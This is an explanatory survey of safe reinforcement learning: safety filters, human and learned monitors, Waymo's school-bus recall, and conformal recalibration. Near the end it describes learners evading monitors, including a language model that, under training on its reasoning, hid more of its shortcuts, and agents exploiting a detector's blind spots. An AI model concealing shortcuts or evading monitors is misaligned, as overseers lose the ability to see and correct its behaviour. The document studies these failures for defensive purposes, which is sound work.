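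A policy can forget how to handle flagged cases, which is a good reason to keep them in the training data after it has learned them. Phan and colleagues similarly found that retraining was more stable when they replaced the original examples with new ones gradually.

The main obstacle to using human monitors is time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

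As a policy gets safer, a person has to watch more observations to find each useful example. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

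Later methods use interventions differently. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward, which works even if the person's correction is poor, while HIL-SERL stores the corrections as training examples. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, and relies on a person only as a last resort.

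Human feedback can also improve the monitor. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) proposes a monitor that reports violations to human operators. If they inspect a failure and change the safety rule, the monitor should adapt to the new rule. Lukina suggests running the monitor on a simplified, readable version of the controller, such as a decision tree. The paper describes a research programme, and its abstract reports no experiments.

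### Learning across a fleet

Companies that operate driverless cars use a slower version of the same process. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describes its version in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A program called the Critic searches driving logs for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for the flagged events and trains the driving software on them. It then tests the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone, and releases it after a safety review. In a separate loop, Waymo trains the software in the simulator with reinforcement learning.

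The cars also carry a safety filter, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also argues that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework".

That risk may remain even with the Critic. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same AI model. If that model gets a situation wrong, the Critic may not flag the resulting mistake and the simulator may not reproduce it. Neither account gives a figure for how much bad driving the Critic misses.

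### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In Atlanta in 2025, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around it, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time.

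Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The feature itself did not change, but with the new predictions it sometimes caused a violation. A car waiting for a school bus would classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

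| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers notice more such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

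Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour and no collisions. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. A safety filter, by contrast, has to react within a fraction of a second. The onboard layer did not stop these manoeuvres, whatever rules it contained at the time.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of which happened after the recall.

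One incident from that month had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car asked a human remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, so retraining it on the autumn's incidents would not have prevented this one. If a company used such answers as training labels without checking them, the mistake would enter the training data.

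In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. The fix clearly did not end the incidents, but the inquiry is not a finding that it failed. Incidents could have become rarer even though most came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the fix is about a year.

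Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is some evidence of improvement, although a car can illegally pass a stopped bus without being cited. To tell how much the retraining and other changes achieved, outsiders would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix.

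## Whether the learner comes to rely on the monitor

Incident counts describe a whole system, including any safety filter that corrects the policy's mistakes, so the system can be safe even if its policy never learned the invariant. Suppose the car trains with a filter that brakes when necessary, and earns 10 points for stopping within a metre of the wall. A policy that always selects coasting can earn the full reward because the filter does all the braking. Its reward would differ from that of a policy that brakes by itself only if the filter were switched off.

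Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if, after training, it still needs the filter in order to behave safely and successfully. They test for this by running each trained policy with and without the filter.

### What to record when the filter intervenes

A learning algorithm works from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the policy proposes "coast" and the filter brakes instead, a designer can choose among three records:

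| Record | Action stored | Reward stored | What the record implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Coast | Task reward | Coasting here slows the car down |
| Proposal with penalty | Coast | Task reward minus penalty | Coasting here slows the car down, at a price |
| Applied action | Brake | Task reward | Braking here slows the car down |

Storing the proposed action correctly describes the car with its filter, but not the car alone. It can also stop the learner from improving. With a minimal-correction filter and the car at 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, proposals to coast, accelerate gently or accelerate hard all become the same braking at about 2.5 m/s², with the same reward and next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this "action aliasing". If the learner estimates returns accurately, its estimates are equal for all these proposals, so an algorithm that moves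 the policy in small steps towards higher estimates has no direction to follow. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the proposed action was still unsafe after 50 updates, and the filter's correction of it was not the best safe action either. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction makes the estimates rise towards safe actions again.

On-policy methods need data from the policy's own choices, so storing the applied action works poorly for them. PPO, for example, makes a recorded action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but when the filter brakes, the policy may have given braking almost no probability. Storing the policy's proposed action avoids this problem because the algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment.

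An off-policy method has to estimate the value of coasting close to the wall from data that contain no example of it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, favours actions it has rarely tried, which may make the estimate too optimistic.

The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) recommends assigning the reward to the action the filter chose, since the learner otherwise credits the wrong action. The review's demonstrations don't test this advice because their filters remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the proposed and applied actions never differ.

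### An experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents, each with a different random seed, for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. The three tasks were keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions and docking one in three dimensions. The algorithms were PPO and SAC. Besides using the three kinds of record, the researchers trained some agents without a filter, either with no penalty or, in the docking tasks, with a penalty for each real violation. They tested every agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

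The spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The main invariant is a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. A craft can therefore obey the limit and still arrive too fast, so the filter doesn't guarantee success.

These are the PPO results for two-dimensional docking, with a simplex filter that simulates its backup controller:

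| Training method | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| No filter, penalty for real violations | 91% | 93% |

When the filter was turned off, success fell from 92% to 34% for agents trained with it and from 73% to 27% for agents trained without it. Training with the filter did not make agents worse at docking without it. The filter kept them safe during training, but they did not learn the speed limit. A drop in success when the filter is turned off is therefore not enough to show that training with it caused the problem. It is more useful to compare training methods by testing all the agents without the filter.

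In three dimensions, the penalised agents did not become dependent on the same filter. They succeeded in 89% of tests with the filter and 92% without it, while the unpenalised agents succeeded in 50% with it and 44% without it.

The size of the penalty may explain this difference. Agents lost 0.001 points for each step with an intervention and at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit. In two dimensions the penalised agents averaged 108 interventions per run, which took only 0.11 points off a return of about 2. In three dimensions the filter seems to have let agents exceed the speed limit, because the unpenalised agents had an average return of −33 with the filter on. Speeding penalties can account for a return that low, but 153 interventions at 0.001 points each can't. The penalised agents therefore probably incurred speeding penalties in training too, and learned to slow down.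 Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

Relying on the filter also saved time. In two dimensions, unpenalised agents with the filter on finished in 483 steps on average, while agents trained on real violations took 709. A policy can keep proposing higher speeds while the filter holds it to the limit. With the study's discount factor of 0.989, a reward that arrives 226 steps later is worth about 8% as much, so a penalty of 0.001 per step was unlikely to change this behaviour.

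Results for the other filters varied. The table covers PPO agents tested without the filter they trained with. The first number in each pair is for agents without a penalty and the second is for agents with one.

| Filter used in training | Dimensions | Success | Steps with a violation per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, stored safe set | 2 | 83% / 89% | 155 / 1 |
| Simplex, simulated backup | 2 | 34% / 46% | 148 / 148 |
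| Minimal correction, stored safe set | 2 | 23% / 80% | 127 / 153 |
| Minimal correction, simulated backup | 2 | 19% / 77% | 115 / 156 |
| Simplex, stored safe set | 3 | 55% / 93% | 134 / 1 |
| Simplex, simulated backup | 3 | 44% / 92% | 152 / 1 |
| Minimal correction, stored safe set | 3 | 54% / 89% | 133 / 6 |
| Minimal correction, simulated backup | 3 | 0% / 0% | 90 / 78 |

Success rates alone can hide a learner's dependence on the monitor. With the first filter in the table, 83% of the unpenalised runs ended in successful docking, but the craft broke the speed limit in about two thirds of steps. With minimal-correction filters in two dimensions, the penalty greatly improved success but not compliance with the limit.

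Hamilton and colleagues recommend the simplex filter with a stored safe set. They suggest it helps learning because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore. Their most consistent method was to penalise real violations without a filter. That method needs violations to learn from, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

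Chance also affected the results considerably. The agents penalised for real violations were trained without a filter, yet four batches of ten such agents, tested alone in two dimensions, had success rates of 68%, 69%, 76% and 93%. The difference between 34% and 46% in the first table could easily be luck.

PPO agents that stored the applied action never docked without the filter, and at most 3% of their runs succeeded with it. On the pendulum task, such agents lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps without the filter, while all other PPO agents lasted the full 200. Hamilton and colleagues think the filter's interventions kept the agents from exploring alternatives, but the mismatch between the policy and its data is another likely cause.

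SAC agents learned the pendulum task equally well from every kind of record. When tested without the filter, those trained with an unpenalised filter failed once in 1,000 tests, and those trained by the other methods never failed. But SAC agents rarely docked successfully, perhaps because the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. The study's finding that dependence is less common with off-policy learning therefore rests mainly on the pendulum task, which was the easiest.

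### A proof for filters that stay on

Oh and colleagues assume that the filter remains in place and ask whether training with it lowers the performance a policy can reach. The policy must maximise its return with zero probability of ever reaching a failure state. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it changes only actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set. Let φ(s, a) be the action the filter applies when the policy proposes a in state s.

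In the filtered problem, every proposal passes through φ before it takes effect, and the reward covers only the task. Suppose a trained policy's return in this problem is within ε of the best possible. By the theorem, its return is also within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve, provided it runs through the same filter. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.

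The proof compares two equations for V(s), the best return attainable from state s. The first is for the filtered problem and the second for safe policies without a filter:

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(s′) ]

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ]

Here r is the task reward and s′ is the state that follows the applied action. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. Because γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, and the two solutions are equal.

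For example, suppose coasting and braking are both safe in some state, coasting is worth 8 points and braking 7, and the filter changes "accelerate" to "coast". Proposing to coast, brake or accelerate is then worth 8, 7 or 8 points respectively, so the maximum is still 8. Closer to the wall, suppose only braking is safe and it is worth 6. The filter changes the other two proposals to "brake", so all three are worth 6, and a policy that proposes to accelerate is as good as one that proposes to brake. The theorem covers the policy and filter together, so it can hold even if the policy depends completely on the filter.

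Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated benchmarks. A small car had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a learned backup controller and accepted a proposed action only if the backup could bring the car almost to a halt. It allowed no violations in training on either task, across five random seeds. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate whether each state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter.

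Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the simulating filter also sped up learning and clearly raised the return, probably because the fastest driving there brings the car close to the wall. The tests support the claim that a filter need not reduce performance. They do not show whether the policies came to rely on the filter, because the researchers never switched it off after training.

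### Where real filters break the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the filter blocks only unsafe actions. Some filters block far more, and training with such a filter cannot recover the lost performance. Hamilton and colleagues tested a minimal-correction filter with a simulated backup on three-dimensional docking. Agents trained without the filter, but penalized for real violations, docked in 80% of tests with it off and only 3% with it on.

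Even a perfect filter can reduce the learner's reward if the invariant is very strict. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in gusty wind and varied its filter's limit on the probability of hitting a building within 20 steps. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to take a long detour and received less reward than with limits of 3% or 5%. The best safe policy was slower in this case, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than that policy.

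Other filters let unsafe actions through, for example when their model omits a danger. Koenighofer and colleagues add that convergence is guaranteed only if the filter's corrections stay the same over time. They also describe filters that become stricter or looser as the agent learns, which don't meet that condition but give the agent more freedom to explore.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to contests between two robots, provided both keep to safe actions. In the experiments, four-legged robots had to reach the far end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The filter was a learned approximation. Violations occurred in 10% of simulated games, even though the robots had trained with the filter and kept it on. Against a human opponent, a real robot had violations in 2 of 10 trials as attacker and 1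 of 10 as defender. Wu and colleagues list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

### Adding or removing a filter later

A policy can also do badly with a filter it never trained with. Wu and colleagues trained robots by four other methods, such as penalizing violations, and added the filter after training. In the attacker-defender version of the game, adding the filter lowered the win rate for three of the four methods, in one case from 68% to 46%. The robots kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct, which made them play worse. The robots trained with the filter won 78% of their games.

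*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem and proposes a remedy for systems that have a model of their environment. Before acting, the agent simulates further learning in the model, with the filter's corrections included, and so avoids many real practice runs.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it before deciding again. Long intervals reduce computation and communication, but ones that are too long can make the system unstable. A filter predicts the state at the end of the interval. If the prediction is unsafe, a backup controller takes over with the shortest interval, and the policy loses 100 points.

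The researchers also trained policies without this filter and its penalty. The table shows the average time between decisions, where longer is better:

| System | Filter and penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The quadrotor's deviation from its target position also tripled. These results show that the filter and penalty together helped, but not how much each contributed. They also don't test whether a policy comes to depend on the filter, because the unfiltered policies trained without it from the start.

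In a further comparison, Haroon and colleagues kept an adjustable penalty for predicted violations but removed the override. On the same three systems, the intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with the full method, and the violation rate reached 35% on the quadrotor. The override therefore seems to have provided a benefit that this penalty could not. On a more complex quadrotor, trained with SAC, the penalty alone worked as well as the full method and led to no violations.

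It is also unclear which kind of algorithm suits a filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC, but in the pendulum experiments of Haroon and colleagues, PPO either chose the shortest intervals or kept triggering the filter. Haroon and colleagues suspect that off-policy methods learn more easily from rare, large penalties because they store and reuse past experience.

### Will the filter be there?

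Hamilton and colleagues want a policy that is safe alone, while Oh and colleagues want a safe combination of policy and filter, so their positions are compatible. If only the combination has to be safe, leaving the invariant to the filter can be an advantage. Koenighofer and colleagues note that an agent need not learn a rule that the filter already enforces, so its reward can be simpler and it may learn faster. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also cites as a benefit that the agent doesn't have to discover how to avoid danger by trial and error.

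The disagreement is over whether engineers can count on the filter being present and correct after training. Suppose a fault disables the filter in 1% of runs, and it otherwise misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. A policy that depends on the filter and makes one unsafe proposal in every run then causes a violation in about 1.1% of runs, compared with about 0.011% for a policy that makes one in only 1% of runs. Most of the dependent policy's violations come from the runs without a filter, so improving the filter's accuracy would do little to reduce them.

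Designers can avoid many of those violations without retraining the policy by having the system hand control to the backup controller when the filter fails, provided the backup still works. A car could then stop at the roadside, for instance, instead of continuing under the policy alone. This is harder when the same fault disables both the filter and the backup, such as a broken sensor they share.

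If the policy may have to act without the filter, engineers need to test it that way, and under more conditions than it was trained in. The cart-and-pole policy of Haroon and colleagues triggered the filter in only 0.04% of steps under normal conditions, but the share rose to 13.9% when the researchers reduced the system's mass by 30%. Varying the mass during training made the policy insensitive to such changes and barely reduced its performance under normal conditions.

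## How learning can undermine the monitor

A monitor, like a policy, can become unreliable when conditions change. Training causes such a change because a policy that learns from warnings starts to visit different states from the ones engineers used to set up the monitor. The policy may learn to avoid the warnings without avoiding the violations. It also learns any mistakes in the monitor's perception or in the stated rule.

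### Each update changes the data

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of violations in common situations and 32% in rare ones. If 90% of violations happen in common situations, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. Training on the warnings tends to remove the common violations first, because the monitor catches nearly all of them and they provide most of the examples. Once rare situations account for half of the remaining violations, the same monitor's overall miss rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%.

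How much this matters depends on why the shares changed:

| | Common violations | Rare violations | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Policy gives up most common violations | 100 | 100 | 166 | 34 | 17% |
| Policy moves into rare situations | 500 | 500 | 830 | 170 | 17% |

In the second row, the system is safer than before, even though its monitor has become less reliable. In the third row, the system is as unsafe as before, and the monitor misses more than three times as many violations. The number of warnings falls in both cases, so an engineer who counts only warnings would conclude each time that the system had become safer.

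A conformal guarantee no longer holds after such a change. Calibrating the monitor separately for each kind of situation helps, because an error rate of at most 5% in every kind is also at most 5% in any mixture of them. But the policy's behaviour within each kind can change too, and then the 5% limit may no longer hold.

A learned monitor may also become inaccurate when the system is updated. Cairoli and colleagues train theirs to make as few errors as possible on a chosen distribution of states, which may not represent the states that matter after the update. A wider margin can compensate for this but causes more false alarms. Retraining the monitor may be the better solution.

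### Recalibrating after every update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which updating the policy causes the change. In the main example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays clear of a margin around it. A smaller margin lets the car drive closer, and the pedestrian may react by stepping further aside. The prediction errors then grow, and the margin is too small for the pedestrian's new behaviour. Measuring the errors again gives a new margin, which changes the driving again.

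Their method handles this circle as follows:

1. Start with a margin large enough to be safe.
2. Run the current policy many times and record the largest prediction error in each run.
3. Calculate q, the margin that the current policy needs.
4. Add an allowance for how much the errors could grow when the policy changes, and use the result as the next margin.
5. Update the policy to suit the new margin, and return to step 2.

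The allowance in step 4 depends on the new margin, which isn't known yet, so the method looks for the smallest margin that satisfies

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here κ limits how much the errors can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. If q is smaller than the old margin and κ is less than 1, the solution is

new margin = (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated drones, the first margin was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. Reducing the margin straight to 1.31 metres would have been correct only if the other drones had not reacted to the change. After five updates the margin had fallen to about 1 metre.

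Step 3 is also stricter than ordinary conformal prediction. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90%, the ordinary method uses the 901st smallest error, and Step 3 uses the 939th. This lets the engineer be 95% confident that this particular margin reaches the target, whereas the ordinary guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of recorded runs. For a 90% target and 95% confidence, the calculation needs at least 150 runs.

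In the pedestrian test, the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction did not account for this. The researchers ran each policy 1,000 times before updating it. With the allowance, the pedestrian stayed within the margin in 90% of runs, the target rate, and the margin settled at about 0.78. Margins based on a single calibration were smaller, about 0.54, and soon covered almost no runs. Margins recalibrated without the allowance also covered almost no runs in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the margin had settled.

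These figures measure whether the guarantee held, not the number of accidents, because a pedestrian can leave the margin without being hit. In the drone test, no method led to a collision. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour when the first drone's policy changed.

A follow-up, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to barrier functions, with a margin that covers errors in the model of the system itself. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, again with a 90% target. The margin covered the model's error in 66.8% of runs when calibrated once, 87.2% when recalibrated, and 99.8% when recalibrated with the allowance. The robot stayed safe in every run under all three methods. Coverage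 of 99.8% is far above the target, which suggests that the allowance was larger than necessary.

The follow-up does contain a calculated example in which an outdated margin causes a violation in every run. The system has to keep a number x from falling below zero, but its model has the effect of the controls backwards, predicting that a positive control raises x when it actually lowers it. The old policy always applies a control of −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. In these runs, a margin of 1.34 covers the model's error 90% of the time. A filter that uses this model and margin applies a strong positive control to keep x away from zero, which drives x below zero every time. The model's error grows with the strength of the control and is now at least 2.5. Recalibrating would not fix this filter, because a larger margin leads to stronger control and an even larger error.

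The example shows that a wider margin is not always safer, although few engineers would deploy a model that is wrong about the direction of its controls.

### What recalibration costs

In the pedestrian test, 1,000 five-second runs add up to about 83 minutes of driving per update. A reinforcement learner may update its policy thousands of times, so recalibrating after every update is realistic only in a simulator. On real vehicles, engineers could keep the policy fixed between releases and recalibrate before each one.

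The allowance also requires a limit on how much a change in the policy can change the errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that their calculated limit grows exponentially with the length of a run. Engineers can estimate the limit from data instead, but this makes the guarantee a little less certain. In both studies, only the margin changed between updates. Retraining a neural network can change some of its actions much more, and the allowance depends on the largest change.

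Other methods avoid some of these costs but promise less. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three of them:

- One reweights old runs according to how likely they are under the new policy. This saves data, but the weights are hard to estimate.
- Another recalibrates repeatedly until the process settles, without guaranteeing anything about the policies along the way.
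- A third adjusts the margin during operation and guarantees only the long-run average error rate, so many errors could follow directly after an update.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the policy instead. It starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how much more often the new policy may choose any action than the safe one does. Suppose the safe policy accelerates near a wall 1% of the time, the new policy would do so 20% of the time, and the cap is a factor of 3. The new policy may then accelerate 3% of the time, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. The method uses recorded data to choose the cap, and returns to the safe policy if no looser cap meets the risk limit. Because the cap multiplies the safe policy's probabilities, the new policy can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, even if that action would be better.

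### Avoiding the warning instead of the violation

Penalizing warnings rewards any change that reduces them. If a monitor detects some violations more reliably than others, the policy can increase its reward by switching to those the monitor tends to miss.

Suppose a car gains 2 points for the time it saves by passing a cyclist too closely, and loses 5 points if the monitor detects the pass. The monitor is a neural network that detects 90% of close passes on the left but only 20% on the right. A close pass therefore averages 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points on the left and 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on the right.

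If the car starts with 100 close passes on each side, the monitor gives 110 warnings. If training moves all 200 to the right, the monitor gives 40. Warnings fall by 64%, but the car passes cyclists too closely as often as before. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of a monitor, because the training algorithm favours whatever scored better.

Blocking doesn't remove the incentive either. If the filter stops every close pass it detects, an attempt on the right still succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points on average. The Road Runner agent exploited a similar gap when it learned to die where the Blocker failed to detect it.

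Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that acted directly on a language model's written reasoning. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The comparison with a physical system holds to the extent that the learner can change what the monitor reads without changing its own behavior. A language model can do this easily, because it can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. A car can't change its true distance from a wall without moving, so if the monitor applies a simple formula to an accurate measurement of that distance, the car can avoid warnings only by satisfying the formula.

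A monitor that interprets camera images is somewhere in between. The car can't edit the images, but it can choose its position, speed and angle, and some choices will produce images that the monitor misinterprets. Monitors that read the policy's internal values are closer to the language model's case. Zolfagharian and colleagues built one for Q-learning agents. It uses the agent's estimates of future reward, which training changes directly. They didn't use its warnings for training, so their results don't show how accurate it would remain if they had.

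Using a learned monitor in training isn't always harmful. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding one to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light.

### Fixed rules and monitors kept out of training

Engineers can make a monitor harder to exploit by writing its rules by hand. Mallozzi and colleagues compare WiseML's hand-written monitors with the learned Blocker: a learned monitor is more flexible in which violations it can recognise, while a hand-written one always blocks the violation as specified. A hand-written rule also has no gaps caused by training data. But someone has to write the rule, and many violations that a person would recognise at once are difficult to express as a formula.

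Another option is to add a second monitor whose warnings never reach the learning algorithm. In the cyclist example, suppose this monitor detects 70% of close passes on either side. It gives 140 warnings both before and after training, while the first monitor's count drops from 110 to 40. The second monitor is less accurate on the left than the first, but its unchanged count shows that the policy hasn't improved.

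Keeping a second monitor's warnings out of training works only if the two monitors have different weaknesses. Two networks trained on the same images from the same camera may well miss the same close passes, so the second monitor should use another sensor, or at least other training data. This adds expense and computing time. Engineers also lose the second monitor's warnings as training examples, which is a serious loss when violations are rare.

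A team can also undermine its second monitor by using it to choose between policies. If the team trains twenty policies and releases the one with the fewest warnings, it favours policies that the monitor wrongly judges to be safe. This effect is much weaker than that of training on a monitor's warnings, but it builds up over many releases. The team can reduce it by using the second monitor to reject bad policies and investigate what made them bad, but not to rank the rest.

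The Gemini report provides some evidence that a signal lasts longer when training does not act on it. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. Google also examined the solutions themselves and found that characteristics associated with shortcuts had increased by 26%. Without that measurement, the drop in mentions could have looked like better behaviour.

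### Errors in perception and in the rule

None of WiseML's agents died in training, but Mallozzi and colleagues assume that the perception component works perfectly and that the designers have modelled the requirements correctly. The monitor relies on the perception component to convert raw observations into conditions such as "facing water". If that component missed water 1% of the time, an agent that proposed 5,000 steps into water during training would drown about 50 times.

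False alarms can be harder to correct than missed hazards. If the perception component misses water and the agent steps into it, the agent loses 10 points for dying even though the monitor gave no warning, so it can still learn from the mistake. If the perception component mistakes a shiny floor for water, the monitor blocks the step and the agent receives a penalty. Because the agent never steps on the floor, it gets no evidence that the floor is safe.

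An error in the rule may have no effect until training changes how the policy behaves. Suppose a car must keep 1.5 metres away from cyclists, but the formula measures the distance from the centre of the car, which is 1.8 metres wide. A cautious policy that leaves 3 metres satisfies both the formula and the intended rule. A policy trained to save time moves closer until it only just satisfies the formula, leaving 0.6 metres between the side of the car and the cyclist. The monitor reports no violations, and neither would a second monitor using the same formula.

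A more cautious margin reduces the danger from small errors of both kinds but makes the filter more restrictive. A separate sensor for the monitor protects against some perception errors, but not a wrong rule.

Engineers have to measure real violations without relying on the monitor to find the remaining errors. They can, for example, record collisions with contact sensors or have people review a random sample of runs. The sample must include runs without warnings, because reviewing only flagged runs can reveal false alarms but not missed violations. Reviewers should also judge whether the behaviour was acceptable, not just whether it satisfied the formula.

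The number of runs needed to measure a monitor's miss rate depends on how rare violations are. Out of 100 violations, a monitor with a 5% miss rate would miss 5 on average and one with a 17% miss rate would miss 17, which is enough to tell them apart fairly well. If one run in 1,000 ends in a violation, collecting 100 violations takes about 100,000 runs. Most of these runs have to take place in a simulator, because the safety filter must be off. Otherwise its interventions would hide whether a violation would have occurred.

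Checking only the violation rate takes fewer runs. In the maze experiment, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 runs to recalibrate after each update and another 500 to test the result. Even if none of 500 runs has a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

Recalibration also depends on measuring violations independently. If the monitor's faulty camera is used to label recorded runs as violations, the calibration data contain the camera's mistakes. The conformal guarantee then applies to the labeled violations rather than the actual ones, and an engineer could recalibrate after every update without discovering the violations the camera misses.
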